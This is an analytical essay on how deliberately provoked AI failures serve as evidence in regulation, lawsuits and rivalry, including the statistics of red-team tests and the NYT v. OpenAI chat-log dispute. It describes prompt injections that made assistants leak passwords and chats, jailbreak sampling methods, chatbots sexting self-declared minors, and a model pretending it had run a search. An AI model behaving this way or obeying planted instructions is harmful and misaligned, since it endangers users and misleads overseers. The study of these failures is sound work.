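# Adversarially elicited AI failures as evidence in regulation, litigation and commercial rivalry

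## How a hostile party makes a model fail, and who judges the result

An elicited failure is misbehavior that someone deliberately provokes in an AI model. Developers provoke such failures in their own products, a practice they call red teaming, to find weaknesses before release. A rival company, a plaintiff, a campaign group or a government may also spend weeks trying to get a chatbot to produce something dangerous or obscene, and then take the transcript to somebody with power over the company that built it. A hostile party is any person or body that gains if others believe the failure is real or punish it. A hostile party can still be honest and entirely right.

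The company usually replies that the tester provoked the failure. That is true of every elicited failure by definition, so it does not help distinguish serious failures from trivial ones. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how these systems produce their answers.

### Why one model gives different answers

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes text one token at a time (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Asking the same question twice can therefore produce two different answers.

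Settings can change the odds of each word. The most familiar is temperature, and raising it makes the choice of words more random. The software raises each word's probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to total 100%. Suppose the model gives one word a 90% chance and another 10%. The less likely word comes up 10% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 1.2% at 0.5, and 25% at 2. A tester using a developer interface can often set the temperature, but an ordinary user of the app generally cannot.

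A model's replies also depend on text that the user never sees. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* describes a system prompt as a set of instructions that the chatbot receives before the user's messages and that developers use to direct its replies. A company can run one model in several products with a different system prompt in each, so a failure in one product may not occur in another.

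The user's own wording matters most, sometimes in unexpected ways. Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network, X. According to screenshots in Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein*, one user asked Grok whether population decline brought down the Roman Empire. Grok agreed with the theory when the user credited it to Musk, but said it was wrong when the user credited it to Bill Gates. Only the name changed, but the user would have had to ask both versions many times to rule out chance.

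Developers add layers of safeguards. Some clean the training data. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that OpenAI had employed large numbers of often low-paid workers to remove toxic material. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Input filters, which are separate programs, screen messages before the model answers them. Product rules can block some accounts, such as those of teenagers, from using a feature. None of these layers stops everything, so developers measure how often they fail. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports how often the model complied with adversarial attacks and what share of prompt injections its input filter missed.

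### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

xAI had reason to count those separately. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and the person who types it wants the forbidden output. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. The user asks for something innocent. The model receives the request and the planted text in one stream, and may obey the planted text.

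Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) described two injections that researchers had demonstrated within a week. One made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a password from the user's inbox. The other made Grok leak the user's chats and other personal information. The Grok injection still worked when the article appeared in August, although xAI had known about it since June.

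The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters for blame, because a company can tell a jailbreaker that he got what he asked for but can hardly say so to someone whose assistant leaked a password during a routine task. Some cases have features of both. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'* (2026) reported that in August 2026 users of X put text in their own profiles that led Grok to post false and ugly claims about Musk. The instructions reached Grok as an injection would, through material it read in the background, but the people who planted them wanted the result, and the victim was not part of the conversation. Journalists also use "prompt injection" loosely, applying it when a user tricks a chatbot into revealing its own system prompt. It is safer to ask who wrote the text and whom it harmed than to rely on the label.

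### From the attempt to the complaint

A tester looking for a particular failure tries many prompts, drops those that do nothing, reworks those that come close and saves the transcript when the model fails. The tester then chooses which transcripts to show, and that choice can mislead even when every transcript is genuine. If an output has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing on each attempt, there is about a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in a thousand attempts. A reader who sees only that transcript cannot tell whether the output is rare or appears every time.

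Wall Street Journal reporters began testing Meta's chatbots in January 2025, after hearing that Meta staff were worried about sexual role-play with minors. They held hundreds of conversations over several months, some from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) reports that both Meta AI, the company's official assistant, and many user-created chatbots took part in sexual scenarios with users who had identified themselves as underage. The newspaper printed extracts from a few of these conversations. It also reported that Meta AI often refused or changed the subject, but not how often, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

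The article appeared on April 26. Three days later, senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that they were "appalled" by the report and called the chatbots' conduct a flagrant violation of parents' trust (US Senate, 2025). A late-May letter about Meta AI on the website of the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) cites the article in its first footnote. Commercial partners reacted as well. The testers had got chatbots with licensed celebrity voices to speak as film characters in romantic scenes, and Disney said it had demanded that Meta stop using its characters this way.

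Officials were therefore acting on a newspaper's account of its own tests. That is a reasonable basis for a letter of inquiry, but it would be a weak one for a penalty. The bodies that can impose penalties differ considerably in how they check evidence. A regulator may be able to demand the company's internal records. A court lets the other side challenge the method, as OpenAI did when it accused The New York Times of having "hacked" ChatGPT to get its evidence. A platform such as an app store can apply its own terms without a hearing, and customers and investors follow no procedure.

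### Three replies from developers

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds, in March 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and a group of them set about teaching it bigotry. The BBC's *Tay* described the outcome as "a holocaust-denying racist". Microsoft switched the chatbot off within 24 hours, by which time it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

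How much those tweets proved depends on which ones a critic picks. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) noted that users had produced some of them by asking Tay to repeat their words, while Tay had composed others itself. The repeated tweets show only that Tay would repeat users' words on request, which was a foolish feature to put on a public account. The tweets Tay composed are better evidence of what the system had learned.

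In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". He also apologized and took full responsibility for Microsoft's failure to foresee the attack, which is compatible with blaming the attackers. The company withdrew Tay rather than trying to repair it in public.

Meta conceded less and attacked the test, though according to Fortune's *Meta changes AI chatbots after report* (2025), it did not deny what its chatbots had done. A spokesman called the use that the Journal described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and spoke of people who spend hours manipulating the product. Meta also said that over 30 days, sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses that Meta AI and AI Studio, its tool for building chatbots, gave to users under 18 (People of Color in Tech, 2025).

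That is one response in 5,000, which is rare but not hypothetical. The figure counts responses, not children, so it could reflect many teenagers who each saw one such message or a few who had long sexual conversations. As for the hours of manipulation, the Journal quoted an internal note in which a Meta employee wrote that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even after a user gave their age as 13. The newspaper's testers found that a short follow-up request regularly got past a refusal. Meta's spokesman and its employee cannot both be right about how much effort this typically takes, and the employee had less reason to slant the answer.

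Meta changed the product anyway, barring accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with Meta AI and sharply curbing explicit audio in the celebrity voices. But in the days before publication, the Journal's testers found that Meta AI still often went along with romantic scenarios when a user claimed to be underage. A sexualized schoolgirl persona also remained available two months after the newspaper had sent Meta transcripts of it.

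Musk's explanation for Grok is the weakest of the three. In November 2025, days after xAI released Grok 4.1, users of X noticed that Grok ranked Musk above practically anyone. It judged him fitter overall than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me". Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* pointed out that he never explained what was adversarial about such straightforward questions. His explanation does not cover the early posts, because asking which of two men is fitter is not an attack. He has a point about the later posts, when the joke had spread and users were competing to extract the most ridiculous boast.

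Other evidence points to a fault in the product. When a reporter for The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* tried the LeBron James comparison on the private version of Grok, the response gave James the better physique, so the flattery seemed specific to the version on X. xAI had also measured a related tendency, sycophancy, before release. Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* cites model card scores of 0.07 for the previous Grok and 0.19 and 0.23 for the two modes of Grok 4.1, where lower is better. These scores are suggestive at most, because sycophancy normally means telling users what they want to hear, which is a different fault from praising the owner to strangers.

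Whether xAI fixed anything is hard to establish. Somebody deleted many of the posts. Particle.news' *Grok's Founder-Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System-Prompt Change* reported that Grok gave different answers within hours, and that xAI had changed the system prompt to stop the model from drawing on old posts by Grok, Musk or the company. But The Verge had found a very similar instruction in an update from three days earlier, which would mean it was already in place while Grok was comparing Musk with Einstein. xAI answered Engadget's questions with "Legacy Media Lies". Musk had blamed users' prompts once before, in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* noted that those posts had also followed an update.

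### Four questions in one dispute

When a company calls a failure "manufactured" or "manipulated", it may be answering any of four questions, and it helps to ask which.

Microsoft, Meta and Musk all accepted that the reported failures had happened. When a company disputes a report, the outcome depends on records, because anyone can fake a screenshot.

The relevant measure of a failure's frequency is its ordinary-use rate, meaning how often it occurs in conversations with users who are not testing the model. Meta's 0.02% is a rough attempt to estimate this rate. A hostile party can rarely supply it because the company holds the conversations.

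Attack effort is how hard the failure was to cause, measured by the attempts, time, skill, money and special access the tester needed. The tester holds the best evidence of this effort, including the unsuccessful attempts, and has an obvious reason to leave those out.

How often a failure occurs and how much effort it takes to elicit are separate questions, though people tend to treat them as one. If few teenagers steer a chatbot toward sex, but the chatbot complies with most of those who do, the failure is rare but easy to elicit. Meta's percentage and its employee's "few prompts" are consistent on that reading. Meta defended itself by citing how rarely the failure occurred, while the Journal's evidence was mostly about how easy it was to elicit.

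Responsibility for a failure depends on what a developer owes to its users and to the people its product can hurt, so it cannot be settled by logs or success rates alone. An attacker's great effort does not always excuse the developer, because the victim of a prompt injection did nothing wrong. A user's bad intent does not always excuse the developer either. After Grok produced sexualized images of real people, including children, at users' request, people sued xAI, claiming it should be liable for the images. Masnick and Bode's *Grok stories* reports that xAI sued one of the users in July 2026.

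## What an elicited failure proves about how often a model fails

A tester who publishes a damning transcript usually wants readers to believe that the model can fail this way, that it often does, or that it does so more than a rival's model. A single authentic transcript proves that the model can fail this way. It proves very little about how often the model fails if the number of attempts is unknown, and nothing about a rival's model that nobody tested.

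A single elicited failure can refute a developer's claim that its model never fails in that way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call red teaming that shows a failure is possible an "existence proof". They largely exempt it from their criticism, which is aimed at people who treat it as a measurement.

### How attempts add up

Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of producing the failure, independently of the others. The probability that a single attempt doesn't produce it is 1 − p, so the probability that none of n attempts does is (1 − p)^n, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

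If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each attempt, a tester who tries once will almost certainly see no failure. With the same model, a tester has a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 tries, a 63% chance in 10,000 tries, and a 95% chance in 30,000 tries.

If only one attempt succeeded, the failure rate remains very uncertain even when the number of attempts is known. One success in 10,000 attempts gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Ten successes in 10,000 would narrow the interval to about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540.

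*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeated sampling can elicit harmful answers to many more questions. The researchers put 313 plainly harmful questions, with no jailbreak, to five small, safety-trained open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

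A program classified those replies, and such programs make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would record a "harmful" answer to 63% of the questions even if the model never gave one. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the program wrongly flagged harmless replies less often than that. Most of Llama's 74% is therefore probably real, provided the program was about as accurate on Llama's replies as on Olmo's.

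The formula also assumes a single value of p, but prompts differ. Take 100 prompts with an average success rate of 1%. If each has a 1% chance, 100 attempts per prompt will succeed at least once on about 63 of them. If one prompt always works and the other 99 never do, the same number of attempts will succeed on only one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how the chances vary across prompts instead of averaging them. From 100 attempts per prompt, its method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The paper also found that more attempts can reverse the ranking of two attack methods. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one did worse than the other on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

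### Clean results and the rule of three

Developers have the opposite problem when they test a model, find no failures and want to call it safe. If n independent attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a run would happen 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

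In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to AI safety tests. If a model passes all 520 prompts, the size of one popular test set, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that failed at that rate would still pass the whole test one time in 20. If a million users a day each sent it one prompt like those in the test, it would fail 5,700 times a day.

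Drug-safety specialists use the same rule when a trial turns up no case of a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If a developer finds no failures in 3,000 conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, but if only 100 of those conversations came from teenagers' accounts, the bound for teenagers is 3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that one should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, which matters here because a test that would have missed the failure puts no bound on its rate.

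Kaur's calculations show that a single failure in a long test can count for or against the developer, depending on which failure rates are being compared. Suppose a tester runs 520 prompts to judge whether a model fails on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. The model should fail about five times at the higher rate and two or three times at the lower one. Exactly one failure is about seven times as likely at the lower rate, so it counts in the developer's favor. If the rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure is about 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate, which makes it weak evidence against the developer. A critic who shows only the failure leaves out the 519 negative results that a reader needs to interpret it.

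### What counts as a separate attempt

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent. In hostile testing they rarely are, because a skilled tester adjusts each prompt in light of the last reply. Kaur counts a series of such prompts as one trial, however long it is, and would count a second trial only if someone started again from scratch. If the Wall Street Journal's reporters used what worked in one conversation with Meta's chatbots in the next, their hundreds of conversations were not hundreds of independent trials.

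Prompts written from a common template are not independent, because a model that refuses one will tend to refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 290 independent ones. At the extreme, repeating an identical prompt to a model with its randomness switched off adds almost no information.

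Ignoring this makes a developer's clean result look stronger than it is. It also strengthens the apparent case of a critic who finds one wording that elicits a failure and publishes 100 transcripts from it, although they show only that this wording works reliably.

### What an attack success rate measures

Testers usually summarize their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the unwanted behavior. Chouldechova and colleagues ask when two such rates can fairly be compared. They treat the rate as an estimate, much as doctors use the survival rate in a drug trial to estimate how future patients will fare. A tester therefore has to say what the rate is meant to estimate beyond the test itself.

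They call that specification a threat model. Its success criteria define which replies count as failures. Its distribution of goals describes what attackers want from the model and how often they want each thing. Its conditions cover such things as the attackers' knowledge, resources and access. The tester then applies the threat model using a sample of prompts and a human or automated judge that scores the replies.

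A fair comparison has two requirements, and a larger sample can't make up for failing either one. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Three-year survival on one drug, for example, shouldn't be compared with two-year survival on another. The second is measurement validity, which means that the prompts and the judge measure what the threat model describes.

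The name "attack success rate" is misleading, which often makes comparisons of these rates incoherent. Many studies count the goals an attacker reached, and some count a goal as reached if any one of many attempts succeeded. Huang and colleagues, for instance, reported that their attack, which varies a model's sampling settings, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for a competing method. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the competing method got one reply. If an attack had a 1% chance of succeeding on each reply, it would succeed at least once in 392 replies 98% of the time.

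Researchers reran the attack on two Llama 2 models to find out how much of its success came from repetition. They used 100 harmful requests and 49 combinations of settings, drawing 49 replies to each request under each combination. When they scored a single reply, the success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. When they counted a success if any of the 49 replies succeeded, the rate rose as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. Over many replies, even a small chance adds up, so a 3% chance per reply becomes a 78% chance of at least one success in 49 replies.

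Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a large study by Chu and colleagues, which gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts but gave the unmodified requests only one. When Chouldechova's team gave the unmodified requests 50 attempts at a temperature of 2.0, Llama 2 7B Chat complied at least once with 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is rough. Still, when a tester reports that an ingenious attack broke a model, the success may be due mostly to repeated attempts.

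Even when everyone gets the same number of attempts, a test can overstate how often a model fails if some of its requests are harmless. The 160 "harmful" requests in Chu and colleagues' study included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without failing. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one of the study's ten requests about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, while seven were borderline and two were fine. The original study had nonetheless reported that jailbreaks succeeded over 80% of the time in that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition.

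Judges distort rates too. If the true failure rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches and FPR is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. In an example from the paper, two models both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet one measures 46% and the other 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them. This happens in practice: another research team noticed that its judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models.

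Grading errors distort a measured failure rate most when failures are rare. Meta gave 0.02% as the rate of sexual content in its AI's replies to teenagers. If that were the true rate, a grader that caught every real case but wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000 would report 0.12%, six times the true rate.

A company that claims its rival's model is worse, or a government that ranks a foreign model below a domestic one, needs equal numbers of attempts, comparable settings, prompts that really are harmful and a judge whose errors don't favor either model. It also needs an attack that succeeds more often against unsafe models than safe ones. In Kaur's terms, a method that succeeds 90% of the time against both gives no information about whether a particular model is safe.

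### From test prompts to ordinary use

Even a 100% attack success rate does not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because hostile testers choose prompts that make it fail, while most users send prompts for other reasons.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted the misbehavior in these replies, then counted it again in real traffic after release. For forbidden content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. Prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they had caused trouble before predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time,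 only slightly better than chance.

The comparison covers only a few categories, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that adversarial prompts are poor predictors. But the paper also reports the method's failures. The method predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the prediction.

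OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally lack the real conversations this test needs. A court can sometimes order a company to hand them over. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. It correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but much less accurate than predictions from private data. WildChat is still a better starting point than a hand-picked transcript for a critic who wants to make a claim about frequency.

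### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Replaying conversations is unlikely to find the rarest failures. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Anthropic, presents a way to forecast rare failures before seeing one. Each query has some probability p of producing the failure, and a tester can often measure p even when it is tiny. The researchers convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in a small test. They plot each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. The researchers extend the line to forecast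 how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce the failure.

Forecasts of the worst-case probability across 90,000 queries, made from tests of 900, came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse tests. Across all the sizes tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. The method assumes that the small test and the later use draw on the same kinds of queries, and that attackers do not adapt. Most of the experiments measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, as a stand-in for harm.

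Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful reply instead of using the stand-in. They sampled from a copy of the model altered to be more harmful, then reweighted the results to match the original. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, but it requires access to the model's internal weights, which a rival or campaigner testing a closed model does not have. They also found that the most effective of 25 innocent paraphrases raised Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful answer to one question from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700.

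That sensitivity makes forecasting harder, since a small test may contain none of the wordings that trigger the failure. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried Jones and colleagues' method on real user prompts labelled toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would open with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which is the more dangerous direction of error for a developer. They attribute such errors partly to rare types of prompt that appear in the large set but not in the small one, and partly to tails that curve away from the straight line.

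*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model produces a rare output, without access to the model's internals. The method generates prompts at random by a fixed recipe, then breaks the rare event into a chain of less rare ones and multiplies their probabilities, so three steps of one in ten make one in 1,000. As few as 200 queries were enough to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce an absurdly long reply. But the estimates hold only for prompts generated by that recipe, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use.

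None of these methods can start from a failure that someone deliberately searched for, because they need prompts drawn by a known procedure, and a person searching for failures keeps whichever prompts produce them. Jones and colleagues observe that optimizing for a behavior can turn up cases "too rare to ever come up in practice".

### When one success is enough

A campaigner may answer that safety is about worst cases and that rates are a distraction, which is correct for some harms. If a model gives out working instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands, the attacker needs them only once and can keep and share them, even if the model refused the previous 10,000 requests. The same is true of a leaked password. An attacker who can automate the attempts also chooses how many to make (n), so a low chance of failure per attempt (p) makes the attack slower and more expensive but does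 not prevent it.

Some failures do their full harm in a single event even though nobody can reuse the output, as when an AI agent permanently deletes a hospital's records or a chatbot produces a sexualized image of a real child. Flattery, political slant and ordinary factual errors do most of their harm by accumulation, so the rate matters and one transcript shows little. Sexual role-play with teenagers is hard to classify because one conversation may hurt a child, but the number of children hurt depends on the rate.

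The defense that a failure is rare is also weaker for a widely used model. Angell and colleagues note that if a model fails once in a million queries and answers a million a day, it will fail about once a day.

Even when one success is enough, someone has to verify it. In some of their experiments, Jones and colleagues counted a reply as useful to a would-be poisoner if it contained a particular keyword, which is reasonable for testing a forecast but would be a poor basis for an accusation. One success also does not show that a rival's model would have refused.

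The worst-case argument is a bigger problem for developers than for their critics, because clean test results are weak evidence against it. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts with no view on whether the model is safe. That regulator should want evidence favoring safety by 100 to 1 before allowing release. A developer relying only on clean results would need 915 prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, but about 92,000 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%. Kaur concludes that for even rarer failures, developers should look for another kind of evidence instead of enlarging the test.

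## The New York Times prompts and the 20 million ChatGPT logs

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying its articles to build the models behind ChatGPT. Exhibit J of the complaint contained outputs that reproduced Times articles, which engineers call regurgitation. The Times had elicited these outputs itself, so they did not show how often ordinary users received copied text. Since then the two sides have searched more than 100 million real conversations for copied text and sent the models over 250 million test prompts, so the record now includes rates of copying for both ordinary use and deliberate elicitation.

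### The hacking charge

Metz (2024) reported in *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’* that OpenAI first called regurgitation a "rare bug". In a February 2024 motion to dismiss several claims, OpenAI accused the Times of having "hacked" ChatGPT. According to BTW Media, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts, excerpts from its own articles, a bug and deceptive prompts to elicit the regurgitated text.

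Ian Crosby, a lawyer for the Times, replied that what OpenAI called hacking was simply using its products to look for evidence of copying. The Times said it had given the model the opening words or sentences of an article and let it continue.

The two accounts are compatible, and how much the prompts matter depends on the claim. If a model continues an article word for word, counting only the text it added, it almost certainly trained on a copy, however odd the prompt. Exhibit J is therefore good evidence of copying during training, but much weaker evidence that people read the Times through ChatGPT instead of subscribing, because few readers would go to that much trouble. A reader could still try the method, since a paywall often leaves an article's opening visible to paste into a chatbot.

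In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some of the claims but allowed the main ones to proceed. By then the dispute had shifted to what ordinary users had received, which only OpenAI's records could show. In March 2026 OpenAI was still asking for the prompts behind Exhibit J.

### Why the judges wanted every log

The publishers, who by then included the Daily News and the technology publisher Ziff Davis, asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and offered 20 million. The publishers accepted that as a first step, and OpenAI then proposed that it, rather than the publishers, search the sample. In a November 2025 letter, OpenAI described finding potentially relevant conversations by matching short runs of words, among other methods.

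Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. In her *Order* of November 7, 2025, she found that OpenAI had not explained why removing users' identities, together with an existing confidentiality order, would not protect their privacy. She also noted that OpenAI had relied on the sampling method from a music publishers' case against Anthropic, in which the judge later ordered Anthropic to produce the whole sample of five million records.

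OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the publishers' own admission, more than 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to their claims about infringing outputs. Wang refused to reconsider because she reasoned that logs without copied text could still bear on OpenAI's defense of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Wang had rejected the proposal to search the logs first and produce only the matches.

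The judges were right on the statistics as well. Calculating how often ChatGPT regurgitates articles requires the logs without matches as well as those with them. If OpenAI had handed over only the matches, the publishers would have had to trust that its search had missed nothing. The logs that seemed irrelevant then became some of OpenAI's best evidence, because its argument that regurgitation is rare rests on the nearly 20 million conversations in which its expert found none.

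### OpenAI's figures

In September 2026 both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, based on facts that nobody can reasonably dispute. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), so OpenAI chose them, and the descriptions of the other side's experiments are also OpenAI's.

| Who ran the test | Material | Result according to OpenAI |
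|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 20 million real conversations | 24 verbatim reproductions (0.00012%) |
| Publishers' experts | Real conversations | 0.00011% for the Times and Daily News; 0.00002% for Ziff Davis; 0.000008% for the Center for Investigative Reporting; 0.000002% for The Intercept |
| OpenAI's expert | Over 68,000 outputs from prompts about 710 randomly chosen works | No reproductions |
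| OpenAI's expert | Over 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 works | An average of 2.3% of the text of each work |
| Experts for the Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts, some using non-public models and developer settings | Partial text from under 2.6% of those publishers' works; on average, under 4.4% of each work that yielded any |

The logs contain 24 cases, or about one in every 833,000 conversations. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly one in 1.3 million to one in 560,000, so chance alone could not explain so few cases in a representative sample if the failure were common.

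OpenAI says the publishers' lower rates confirm its own. If each expert looked only for his own client's articles, the rates should be added together, which gives 0.00014%, a little above OpenAI's figure. The Intercept's rate, one in 50 million, can't come from the 20 million logs alone, because a single case in them would be a rate of one in 20 million. Some of these experts must have used a larger pool of conversations or counted differently.

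The study of 68,000 outputs adds little because it is too small to confirm the rate in the logs. At that rate, 68,000 outputs would contain 0.08 reproductions on average, and a test of that size would find none 92% of the time. By the rule of three, finding none in 68,000 independent outputs gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.0044%, some 37 times the log rate.

The outputs were also not independent, since there were about 96 for each work. If regurgitation depends mainly on which articles a model has memorized, the better sample size is the number of works, 710, which gives an upper bound of 0.42% of works. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, so ChatGPT might reproduce up to about 46,000 of them in answer to such prompts and still be within that bound.

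The adversarial results are hard to compare with the log rate because the percentages measure different things. The 0.00012% is a share of conversations, the 2.3% is a share of text, and the 2.6% is a share of works. OpenAI doesn't give an attack success rate, meaning the share of prompts that produced copied text. Averages can also hide large differences between articles. ChatGPT would score 2.3% across 19 articles if it reproduced 44% of one and none of the other 18.

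The Times alone asserts 6,030,928 articles, according to PPC Land. If the 2.6% ceiling applied evenly across the publishers, the experts could have drawn some text from up to about 157,000 of them. That supports the claim that OpenAI's models memorized parts of many articles, but it doesn't measure how often users see that text.

The publishers say OpenAI has compressed tens of billions of consumer conversations for storage. If the 20 million logs are representative, 40 billion retained conversations would contain about 48,000 verbatim reproductions, or between 31,000 and 71,000 allowing for sampling error. Most would probably be short, since the two longest that OpenAI reports from the logs were 29 and 43 words.

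The regurgitation rate also depends on which conversations are counted. Regurgitation could be very rare across all of ChatGPT's use and still be fairly common when somebody asks for a news article, because conversations about code or dinner plans give ChatGPT no occasion to repeat one. OpenAI said the publishers had conceded that fewer than 0.01% of the conversations related to the output claims, which would be fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million in the sample. Twenty-four reproductions would be more than 1.2% of those. This is only a rough illustration, because the publishers made the concession before they had searched the logs.

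### The publishers' case against the sample

All of this depends on whether the 20 million conversations resemble the rest. In July 2026 the publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs in court, asked for sanctions against OpenAI, arguing that the conversations are not representative (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

Their main complaint is that after the Times sued, OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer conversations because users had deleted them or turned off the setting that saved them. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers say the deletions continued, even among conversations already selected for the sample.

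OpenAI made many of these deletions because users asked for them, but they can still bias the sample. Someone using ChatGPT to get around a paywall may be more likely than other users to delete the conversation. If users deleted a third of all conversations, and regurgitation was ten times as common in those as in the rest, the true rate would be four times the rate in the surviving logs. The public version of the motion redacts the share that OpenAI deleted, so outsiders can't work out how large the bias might be.

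The publishers also object to OpenAI replacing some of the selected conversations. It replaced over a million because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. Elsewhere in the motion, the publishers put the total at 10% of the sample and "over two million", although the itemized figures add up to about 9%. They argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages to answer a question (retrieval-augmented generation).

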